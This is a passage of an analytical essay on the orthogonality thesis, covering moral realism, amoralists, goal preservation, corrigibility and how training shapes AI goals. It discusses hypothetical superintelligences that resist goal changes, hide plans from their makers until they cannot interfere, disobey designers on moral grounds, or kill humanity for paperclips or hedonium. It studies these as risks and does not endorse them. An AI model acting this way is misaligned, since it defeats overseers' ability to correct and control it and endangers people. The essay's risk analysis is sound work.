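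This is correct as a point about imagination, and it is another reason not to treat the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. But the creationist and the machine that believes 2 + 2 = 5 both have false beliefs that lead to bad forecasts, and a paperclip maximizer need not have any such belief. It might agree with us about every moral question and still want paperclips. The comparison therefore supports the second premise but not the third.

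The comparison with mathematics may be too favorable even for the second premise. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a mistake in arithmetic sooner or later leads to a contradiction or a practical failure, such as a collapsed bridge, while a mistaken moral outlook may lead to neither. If reasoning mainly makes a mind's views more consistent, two minds that start with different moral convictions could each reason perfectly and still end up with different moralities, each consistent. A realist can reply that reasoning also gives us insight into new truths, as it seems to when we grasp why an axiom must hold. But the realist then has to explain how this insight works and give a reason to think an artificial mind would have it.

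Evolutionary debunking arguments raise a further doubt. We may believe that we should look after our children because ancestors who believed it left more descendants, as they would have done whether or not the belief was true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, write that such arguments "raise foundational challenges" even to stating the problem of giving AI the right values. If these arguments are right, humans have little moral knowledge to pass on, and a machine that learned its ethics from our writings would start from the same unreliable convictions. A superintelligence might do better than we have, but it would have no obvious way to check its answers.

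In *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether there is a natural category of the good for minds to discover, one participant argues that neither humans nor language models have found it yet. The participant says people reason about morality fairly well in situations close to their normal experience, but that both their intuitions and their theories "fail massively" elsewhere. Deciding what to do with unrivalled power over every other creature is very far from normal experience.

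Some people look to history for evidence that intelligence and decency go together. In a summary of his article, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong's list of scientists who behaved badly includes two committed Nazis, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard. Even a strong correlation would be hard to apply to machines, because great scientists also had parents, friends and a normal capacity for pity, any of which might explain their politics better than their intelligence does.

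Bostrom accepted a version of the second premise as early as 2003. He wrote that "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", a superintelligence could easily surpass us in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its motives would still be up to its designers. For him and most defenders of the orthogonality thesis, the dispute is about the third premise.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

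Internalism is more plausible than it may sound. Suppose a man says that eating meat is terribly wrong, but he orders a steak without any reluctance, feels no guilt, and would not give up meat even if doing so required no sacrifice. We would probably doubt that he meant what he said. Internalists explain this doubt by saying that making a moral judgement includes having some motivation to act on it.

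In the survey Dung cites, 41% of metaethicists accepted internalism or leaned towards it, and 45% favoured externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motive to do it. The objection depends on both realism and internalism. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would favour both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

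Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the objection requires. According to what Dung calls conditional internalism, a moral judgement motivates anyone who meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet it. Many internalists accept, too, that other motives can outweigh the moral one. People who believe they should give more to charity often feel some inclination to do so but spend the money on a holiday instead. If a machine's moral motive counted for as much as a thousand paperclips, and killing everyone would gain it a million, it would kill everyone despite that motive.

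Dung sets all this aside and grants the strongest form of internalism, on which a moral judgement always motivates. He argues that the objection still fails, because of what philosophers call the amoralist, someone who has an excellent theoretical understanding of morality but feels no inclination to do what she calls right. She may be a professor of ethics who writes fine papers and gives wise advice. Psychopaths may be real examples.

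Externalists take the amoralist at her word and conclude that moral knowledge doesn't have to motivate. Strong internalists can't, but they don't usually deny that people like her exist. They say that she isn't really judging acts to be right or wrong. She may use "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong", or she may lack the concept. In either case, her lack of motivation disqualifies her from making moral judgments, and being more intelligent wouldn't change that.

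A superintelligence in her place could say that killing is wrong, explain why better than anyone has before, and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Strong internalism doesn't rule this out. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

His argument shows that the second and third premises support each other less than they seem to. If moral knowledge means being able to give the right answers, a superintelligence would very likely have it, but the amoralist has it too and doesn't act on it. If moral knowledge includes caring, whoever has it will be moved to act, but we no longer have a reason to think that intelligence is enough to produce it.

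An internalist could insist that the amoralist lacks a real piece of knowledge, which a superintelligence would by definition have. But the amoralist can predict which acts people will condemn, which arguments will persuade them and how guilt will affect them. Whatever she lacks doesn't seem to make her worse at forecasting or planning, and the elimination argument is about a machine that excels at those. Sekatskaya, who is sympathetic to the idea of moral machines, also separates recognizing an obligation from having to fulfil it. Sekatskaya observes that a free agent can break a moral law, unlike a physical one, and that praise and blame would make no sense otherwise.

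According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton thinks that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other, and he points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If they do, a system that became superintelligent would normally acquire moral abilities as it learned, and engineers couldn't easily remove them without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

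Dung replies that Railton's argument concerns abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns goals. A machine could be the best in the world at answering "What ought I to do?" and still not have the goal of doing it. I think this is right about moral reasoning but doesn't fully answer Railton. His phrase is "responsive to ethically relevant features", and responding to someone's pain could mean more than describing it correctly.

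However, the evidence from psychopaths comes from human brains, in which one long evolutionary history produced both sympathy and reasoning. An AI system that learns in a very different way may not link the two.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant offered a different basis for the third premise. Hume thought reason only tells us how to get what we want, but Kant thought it also governs what we should want, and that a fully rational agent would act only on principles it could will everyone to follow. If he was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then making machines more intelligent will also make them more moral.

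Parfit's example of a man who ignores future Tuesdays is the best-known argument that some desires are irrational in themselves. Suppose the man must choose between an operation next Tuesday that will cause 90 units of pain and one next Wednesday that will cause 5. He gives pain on future Tuesdays a weight of zero, so for him the Tuesday operation counts as 0 × 90 = 0 and the Wednesday operation as 1 × 5 = 5, and he chooses Tuesday. He has made no factual mistake. He knows that the pain will be dreadful, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. If his choice is still irrational, it must be because his desire is irrational. And if a desire can be irrational, wanting to turn everyone into paperclips might be irrational too, and a superintelligence might see that it is.

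Bostrom can accept every step of this argument except the last. The man still plans superbly, and a superintelligence could do the same without being fully rational. That would be possible even if there were moral facts that motivated anyone who fully understood them. Bostrom focuses on intelligence in his narrow sense because it helps us predict what a powerful system will do, whether or not we would call the system rational.

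The elimination argument requires a machine that can outplan humanity, and such a machine is just as dangerous if we don't call it "rational." The definition used in this reply is therefore harmless here, although the reply is sometimes accused of winning by definition. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) makes a similar point about Kant. Even if all rational agents with conscious goals would converge on the same values, a "myopic machine" could be "superefficient at manipulating its environment to satisfy its desires" without being that kind of agent.

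Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, thinks Bostrom underestimates the trouble that the Tuesday man's preferences would cause him. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday arrives it will no longer be in the future, so she will be horrified and cancel. To make sure the surgery happens, she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan.

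Petersen argues that Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week. Bostrom says that intelligent agents have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals, so by Bostrom's standards Hortense is bad at means-ends reasoning. Street wanted to defend indifference to future Tuesdays, and she also invented a creature that could coherently have it. Every Tuesday this creature still feels pain but becomes completely calm about it. Petersen agrees that the creature is coherent, but he would describe it as avoiding distress every day.

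The Hortense example is a good argument that her particular desire interferes with planning, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer. Her trouble comes from wanting one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, and a paperclip maximizer has the same goal every day. Petersen also mentions a harder case for Kant's followers. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose desire to maximize the world's suffering is thoroughly coherent, so consistency gives him no reason to stop.

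### Learning what the goal is

Petersen therefore looks for another way to connect intelligence with ethics. He describes himself as playing devil's advocate, and he relies mostly on claims that Bostrom already accepts. His argument starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what to do, and it does not assume that moral truths have some special power to motivate.

The instruction "maximize paperclips" leaves many questions open, such as whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they would snap if anyone tried to use them. A programmer couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

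Learning requires a standard of success. A machine that is learning whether to mine ore can check whether mining leads to more paperclips. It can't check its final goal in the same way, because any further goal it used as the standard would be its real final goal. Petersen proposes that the machine could aim at coherence, the best overall fit among the possible versions of its goal, the ways of achieving them and its beliefs about the world. He thinks people do something like this when they work out what they really want.

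Petersen then argues that the machine's goals would have to fit with those of others. To carry out any long plan, it must be able to count on its later selves. Because software can copy and rewrite itself, the machine would see no sharp difference between a future self and a descendant that carried on the same project. Petersen extends this reasoning back to the designers. They started the project, so their intentions are relevant to what the goal is, and they wanted paperclips that someone could use, which requires a world with people and paper.

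Even if the designer built the machine to take revenge on her first boss at an office supply store, Petersen says that her goals grew out of other people's goals, and the machine would have no clear way to separate hers from theirs. It would have to reconcile everyone's goals. He thinks that doing this impartially is more or less what ethical reasoning is, and that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it.

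The step back to the designers is the argument's weak point. A machine has an obvious reason to cooperate with its future selves, because they will carry out its present goal, but its designers' intentions don't help it in that way. People can understand where a goal came from without feeling bound by the process that produced it. They know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. Petersen's conclusion follows much more easily for a machine that treats its goal as still unsettled and takes its designers' intentions as evidence of what the goal should be. Whether a machine does that depends on how people design it, so intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

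Petersen himself points out another gap in his argument. Someone might specify a prototype paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the permitted range of sizes, and leave the machine nothing to learn about its goal. If a goal that simple could drive a superintelligence, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That is high enough to affect how much money people should spend on preventing the danger, which is partly why he wrote the paper.

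### Why expect minds to agree?

A critic could refute the orthogonality thesis by showing that a superintelligence could not have some large class of goals, which Armstrong calls incompleteness. The moral objection requires a much stronger claim, that superintelligences with many different makers and starting points would end up with the same few goals, and that these goals would be good. Armstrong calls the first part of this claim convergence and thinks its appeal depends on the wording. The idea that all rational beings would follow the same morality sounds plausible, but the idea that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task sounds ridiculous, even though both descriptions could apply to the same machines.

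He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a little unfair, because a chess computer understands only chess, and the objection is about minds that understand everything. But anyone who thinks this broader understanding would lead a machine to act morally should be able to explain how.

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so every agent must claim a right to them. Because an agent bases this claim only on being an agent, consistency requires it to grant the same right to all other agents. Armstrong mentions that the computer scientist András Kornai has used this argument as a starting point for thinking about AI. But although a paperclip maximizer needs freedom of action and will try to get it, it doesn't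 need to claim a *right* to it. If it never makes that claim, consistency doesn't require it to grant the right to anyone else.

Armstrong also asks why people who doubt that designers can control a machine's goals so often expect those goals to converge. Accidents and programming errors might just as well make them more varied. That a superintelligence won't have the goals we intended is no evidence that it will have better ones. Dung says critics of the thesis would need to show that a mind must have particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He leaves open whether this might be true of the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

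Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but still gives it some probability, and he accepts that this lowers the risk of catastrophe somewhat. The risk could fall to zero only if all the premises were certain. The reduction in risk to humans may also be smaller than it seems.

### Would a moral superintelligence keep people alive?

Even if all three premises are true and a superintelligence does what is right, it will spare humanity only if sparing humanity is right, and some serious moral theories suggest that it is not.

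According to hedonistic utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that if this theory were correct, a powerful AI might convert the accessible universe into what he calls hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so "a likely consequence is that we all die" (Bostrom, quoted in Häggström, 2014, *Superintelligence odds and ends II*).

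This machine counts every human pleasure and pain equally with anyone else's, so it isn't indifferent to people in the way a paperclip maximizer is. But it values the pleasure rather than the person, and it could produce more pleasure by using our atoms for something else.

Bostrom doesn't want to make this sacrifice and suggests a compromise. We could give almost everything to hedonium and keep one galaxy, the Milky Way, for ourselves. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so the loss would be only about one part in a hundred billion. Bostrom says someone could prefer this and still place "great weight on morality".

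Häggström doesn't see how the size of the rest of the universe could justify keeping the Milky Way as a preserve for humans. The choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so he thinks other galaxies are irrelevant. By his illustrative figures, the preserve might hold 10²⁴ flourishing beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, or 10²¹ times as many. Pointing to the rest of the universe would be like excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve. But if hedonistic utilitarianism is true and a superintelligence is bound to act on it, the machine will have no moral reason to leave us a galaxy, whatever we prefer.

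He adds that every sentient creature may suffer more than it enjoys, and that evolution may have made us too deluded about our own happiness to notice. If so, the highest total a universe could reach would be zero, with nobody in it, and a superintelligence that followed the theory would try to exterminate all sentient life.

Other moral theories would give us more protection. Many people believe that everyone has a right not to be killed, and that nobody may override it just because someone else would make better use of the victim's body. A superintelligence that acted on such a theory would leave people alive even if killing them would greatly increase the total amount of pleasure, but it might not let us have much more than our lives. In a draft of *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other creatures on Earth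 may be "objectionable and unwise", and compares it to a person's selfishness. Sekatskaya expects that a truly moral AI would be obliged to disobey its designers wherever their values were mistaken, and she thinks one likely mistake is treating the AI itself as a mere tool.

Dung says in a footnote that if humanity's extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose paper Häggström was answering, say that it would then hardly make sense to speak of a "risk". Häggström agrees up to a point. But people who would accept extinction for that reason would still have to be sure that the machine had found the correct moral theory, and by then it would know far more about ethics than anyone who could check its work.

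## Would a superintelligence question and change its own goals?

People often rethink what they live for without first deciding whether moral truths exist. A lawyer may decide that money matters less to her than she thought, and retrain as a nurse. A superintelligence would be better than her at every kind of thinking, so it ought to be better at this kind too. If it asked itself whether paperclips were worth making, it might stop making them.

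Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this thought into a charge that the usual argument for AI risk is logically invalid. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People may realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

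They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but much more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal someone has supplied. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different things.

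Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would threaten our existence. The game-playing program AlphaZero is far better at chess and Go than any person, but it has no information about anything beyond the board, and they ask how such a program could come to act outside the game.

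A program that learns only from board positions will never question its goals. But instrumental intelligence need not be narrow. The paper quotes a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A machine with enough of that ability could deal with banks, laboratories and armies, and it would be dangerous whether or not we called it generally intelligent. Both premises can use "intelligence" in this sense, so the charge now rests on the claim that a machine with such broad abilities would also revise its goals.

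### Being able to reconsider a goal

Müller and Cannon consider four ways a superintelligence might fail to question its goals, change them and act on the new ones. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or be able to but not do it. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but go on acting as before. Müller and Cannon find all four implausible because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

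Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that we can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because in AI research a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He says it would think about its instrumental goals all the time, but he isn't sure how often it would think about its final goal. People reflect on their lives more than other animals do, so a more intelligent being might do so even more, though he admits that this is a wild extrapolation. His main disagreement is that he thinks reflection would rarely or never lead a superintelligence to revise its final goal, outside some special situations.

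The two sides debate this question using the example of a superintelligence that wants only to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that it would realize it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they never seem to suppose it would realize that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon say that this line between what it would and wouldn't realize "seems to be arbitrary".

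Häggström answers that calling a thought accessible to a machine could mean either that the machine can consider whether the thought is true or that it can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything we can. But we can all consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and becoming more intelligent won't bring us any closer to believing it. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. The ethical conclusion that it does would be a mistake under that definition, and the machine would be too intelligent to make it.

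This depends on an interpretation his opponents didn't intend. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion that Cannon opened, one of the paper's authors explains that they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, minimal pain and maximal pleasure. The Go machine might well agree that killing everyone would reduce utility in that sense. Häggström considers this reading too, and replies that the machine would still have no reason to care. A commenter in the discussion also argues that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. The orthogonality thesis therefore requires a machine that can think about ethics, or about anything else, without finding a reason to change its goal.

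### Paperclips or staples

Suppose a machine wants paperclips, and its makers offer to change it so that it wants staples instead. If it refuses, it expects to make a million paperclips next year. If it accepts, it will make three million staples, plus the 2,000 paperclips already on the production line. To decide, it needs some standard for comparing the two futures, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will accept only if

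E(paperclips if it changes) > E(paperclips if it refuses).

It refuses because 2,000 is less than 1,000,000. It gives no weight to the three million staples or to the delight its later self would take in them.

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to that goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals. A machine that was buying steel to make paperclips would switch to another metal if that worked better.

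Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals is in a sense more basic than survival. Software can copy itself or move to another computer, so losing one particular body may not matter to it. If its goal is to make paperclips, a copy with the same goal would serve that goal better than the original would if it survived but switched to making staples.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal than making paperclips, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, and then do that". Miller and colleagues make a similar distinction, using a machine whose goal is to do one thing if an unproved mathematical conjecture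 is true and another if it is false. When somebody settles the question, the machine will behave differently, but its goal will be the same.

The answer to Lindenfors is correct by definition, but it doesn't show which kind of goal real machines will have. Häggström later concedes that it involves "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which is part of what he is defending. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. A machine's goal might change as the machine reflects, but there might be only a limited number of goals it could settle on. Designers would then have to find out which of these were good for people, and give the machine an initial goal that led to one of them.

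### When changing goals pays

Whether a machine has reason to preserve its goal depends on the results it expects, so in some cases it should accept a new one. Suppose the makers of the paperclip machine will almost certainly switch it off if it refuses to want staples instead, so that refusing leads to an expected 50,000 paperclips. If it accepts, they will reliably make 100,000 paperclips on its behalf. In this case the machine should accept the new goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

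Häggström gives a grander example, in which a stronger AI captures the machine and can read its source code. The captor orders the machine to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The machine obeys because that results in more paperclips. Häggström adds that this reasoning holds under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory partly meant to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

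Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Social signalling. Others may be able to see what the agent wants and treat it accordingly. For instance, they may refuse to make deals with it unless it values keeping its word for its own sake.
- Other agents' preferences about its goals. The agent may change its goals to satisfy these preferences, as in the Kebnekaise case, or to frustrate them.
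- Its own preferences about its goals. It might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Storage costs. Part of a complicated goal may take more memory or processing than it is worth.

The machine in Miller and colleagues' story changed its goals as a signal to its programmers, who would not have trusted a bare promise. A good reputation can sometimes make a promise believable, but not when the machine would gain enough by cheating. A machine that can rewrite its goals also has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can win back trust by rewriting them again. Others therefore have less reason to rely on its reputation.

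The machine might delete some of its values to save storage. Suppose it has elaborate rules for valuing paperclips made of some rare alloy. The rules have a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and if they do, they will be worth a million paperclips to it. Their expected value is therefore one paperclip (10⁻⁶ × 10⁶). If storing them uses resources that could otherwise make ten paperclips, the machine should delete them.

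None of this offers people much protection from a superintelligence that already has unrivalled power. It would have nobody to impress or obey. It would want to become compassionate only if its makers had given it that wish, and saving memory is no reason to start caring about humans. If anything, the need to save memory could lead it to drop complicated goals, and human welfare is a very complicated one.

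Bostrom admits that people are often happy to let their values drift, partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't yet feel that love or like children in general. He suggests that this person has reasons to accept the change based on values they already hold. They may already value becoming someone who cares in this way, or they may want the experience of being a parent and accept the new values that come with it.

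That probably doesn't explain every change of heart, and Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent agent can change its goals. But it can also keep them. One commenter on Cannon's post pointed to the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who kept trying to prove Fermat's last theorem until he succeeded. Another imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist, both growing more intelligent. Neither needs to switch sides, because their loyalties came from history and not from an argument they could find to be wrong.

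### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that means-rationality allows an agent to abandon a goal.

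In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Declining isn't irrational, because she no longer has the goal. They argue that dropping the goal wasn't irrational either, because she didn't turn down any cake while she still had the goal. She never fails to take a means required by a goal she has at the time.

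The obvious reply is that on Monday she knowingly did something that would lead her to refuse cake. A critic develops this reply with another example in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because keeping the goal is a necessary means to painting the wall.

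The paper answers that a goal is a special sort of means. It would normally be irrational for Marian to throw away the paint she needed for the second day. But if she throws away the goal, she will never fail at something she is still trying to do. The critic replies that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not a failure follows.

The critic has the better of this exchange if what Marian wants is a blue wall. Her goal is about the wall, and throwing away the goal leaves the wall just as unpainted as throwing away the paint. The timing argument fits a different sort of agent, one that only wants to avoid failing at whatever it happens to be aiming at. Another commenter expressed a closely related difference in two formulas. Let Vₜ be the agent's values at time t, with V₀ its values now, and let sₜ be the state of the world at time t. The agent might maximize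 either of these:

- E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], which judges every future moment by the values it has now.
- E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], which judges each moment by the values it will have then.

An agent has a reason to protect its values if it maximizes the sum with V₀, its initial values. If it instead maximizes the sum with Vₜ, the values it holds at each time t, it will want to rewrite its values immediately so that they are very easy to satisfy, for example by making itself want the world to be exactly as it already is.

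The commenter who gave the formulas had argued that people roughly judge the future by their present values, that current AI systems seem to do so a little, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan says that his argument doesn't depend on either formula and that he isn't predicting what any agent will do. He claims only that an agent that abandoned its goal would not be instrumentally irrational. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their values for other reasons.

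This concession helps the elimination argument more than the timing problem hurts it, because the argument depends on predicting how a machine will behave. A machine that guards its goal is just as dangerous if rationality merely permits it to. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine what to expect of agents whose desires are picked at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found a bias towards preserving those desires, but not towards self-preservation. This agrees with Bostrom that goals are more basic than survival, but such a bias is much weaker than a rule that agents will always preserve their desires.

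Resistance to change also depends on how the designers build the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is about constructing goals that an agent will let people update. (A "corrigible" system is one that lets people correct it.) Rewarding the agent for accepting updates could cause a new problem. If the makers promised the paperclip machine two million paperclips for becoming a staple machine, it would stop resisting and start trying to get itself changed. The paper calls such an incentive goal tampering. To test for it, we cap the value of a future in which the goal changes at the value of the same future with the goal preserved, then check whether the agent's best action changes.

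The paper also calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives the machine reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without the second condition, a machine could accept every correction while building a successor that accepted none. If designers can build such goals into a superintelligence, it need not resist correction. But it would accept corrections because they had designed it to, not because it had thought about its goal and concluded that the goal was flawed.

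### When its picture of the world changes

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that the usual case for goal preservation, which he calls the finality argument, misunderstands what goals are. He objects that an agent's understanding of the world affects both what its goal means and whether it regards the goal as valid. He accepts that defenders have plausible answers to two common objections. One is that people change their ultimate goals, to which defenders can reply that evolution left us with motives so muddled that we never had a single final goal. The other is that never reconsidering a goal looks unintelligent, to which they can reply that it may only look that way to humans.

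His point about meaning is close to Taylor's point about changing concepts. He imagines us receiving an instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. We could read the instruction as its writers did, but then nobody could carry it out. Or we could try to work out what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. More precise language doesn't remove the problem. A metre is defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and that definition makes sense only as long as our physics does. Petersen suspected that an exact enough description of a paperclip might leave a machine nothing to learn about its goal, but Totschnig replies that no description is ever that exact.

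He is probably right, and designers who hope to fix a machine's behaviour with a carefully worded goal should worry about it. But a machine could reinterpret its goal in any direction. It might decide that a paperclip isn't a paperclip unless somebody can use it, and so keep people around, or it might equally decide that any bent piece of matter will do.

Totschnig gives more weight to an argument about validity. He says that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal's validity depends on some value it serves and isn't simply given. People make paperclips, for example, because they value tidy papers. The machine would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognized. He considers this argument "incontrovertible".

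This account describes instrumental goals very well, but not final goals, which by definition an agent doesn't pursue for the sake of anything further. If the machine gave up paperclips because they didn't serve some value, we could say, as Häggström said to Lindenfors, that this value had been its final goal all along. Totschnig could object that this assumes agents have fixed final goals, which is the point in dispute. But he would still have to explain why a machine that understood the idea of a valid goal would care about having one. Similarly, knowing moral truths doesn't by itself explain why a machine would act on them.

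He concludes with the good news that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded and the bad news that we can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under our control. Even if he is right, the good news is not very reassuring, because a machine that chose its own values could choose ones that gave no weight to human survival.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to him with a less philosophical reason to expect goals to change. An agent that would never knowingly change its goal might do so by accident, because its model of the world can't be perfect. A perfect model would have to be as complex as the world itself. Real systems have to approximate, so they may also settle for a good action they can find quickly instead of searching for the best one. In some branches of AI, a goal is something a system either achieves or doesn't, more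 like making "enough paper clips" than making "as many as possible".

Dennis also questions whether an agent must change its final goal to be autonomous. She imagines an agent that makes paperclips because its final goal is to serve humanity. When it judges that the world has enough paperclips, it starts making something else. Its final goal never changes, but most people would probably call it autonomous. Humans might also be able to give a machine its highest values, if they could specify them accurately, whereas Totschnig expects the machine to find them for itself.

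Accidents like those she describes are a good reason not to treat goal preservation as a law. They are more likely in a clumsy system than in a superintelligence, which would know about the danger and could take precautions. They also wouldn't tend to make a machine kinder, and one that started out caring about people could lose that goal by accident too.

### Knowing what people meant

A common reaction to the paperclip story is that no superintelligence could be so stupid, because it would surely know that its makers wanted some paperclips but didn't want to be turned into them. Müller and Cannon note that this puzzle is called the "singularity paradox", and they quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's description of machines that people fear will be "too dumb to possess common sense".

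The machine in the paperclip story has common sense. What its makers meant is a question of fact, and it would know the answer better than anyone. Suppose it has two plans. One will produce a thousand paperclips and please its makers, and the other will produce a billion and horrify them. If its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, it will prefer the second plan even though it correctly predicts their horror. That prediction does give it a reason to hide the plan until they can no longer interfere.

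A commenter on Cannon's post says that a superintelligence that cared only about Go would presumably answer quiz questions about consciousness and suffering correctly, but wouldn't care about either. To help readers imagine this, the commenter describes a simulated world full of unconscious characters, in which the reader has to make sure that white wins a game of Go. If black wins, all real humans, who are locked up elsewhere, will be tortured forever. Bribing the simulated people, gaining power over them and even killing them would then seem sensible. Readers need strange beliefs to think this way, but the commenter points out that a real Go-maximizer wouldn't need them. It could know that people were conscious and give this no more weight than we give to the feelings of coloured blocks in a video game.

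Miller and colleagues ask what you could say to a paperclip maximizer that was about to kill you and make paperclips from your atoms. If it had decided to kill you because of an arithmetic mistake, you could save yourself by pointing out the mistake. Otherwise, you would have to convince it that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips. Telling it that its makers never intended this wouldn't help, because it would already know.

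If a machine's final goal were to do what its makers meant, its behaviour would improve as it learned more about their intentions, and it would have a reason to welcome correction when it had misunderstood them. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom describes an AI rather like this, whose final value stays essentially the same while the AI comes to understand it better. He says that how to build such an AI is "an open question". Part of the difficulty is that a system may acquire its goals before it can understand what its makers want. By the time it does understand, it may already have a different goal and a reason to keep it.

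## What goals does training give AI systems?

In Bostrom's paperclip story somebody gives the machine its goal, but nobody writes a goal into a modern language model. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developers start with random parameters and have the network predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. The developers then train the model on examples of good answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program and a grader, often another program, scores the attempts. Gradient descent then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

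Every stage of training rewards a model's behavior, so two models with different goals could get the same scores by behaving identically in training, then act differently later. The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence could have either goal. We need a reason to expect training to produce goals that give human survival no weight to support the premise that real systems may well get them.

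### Counting the possible goals

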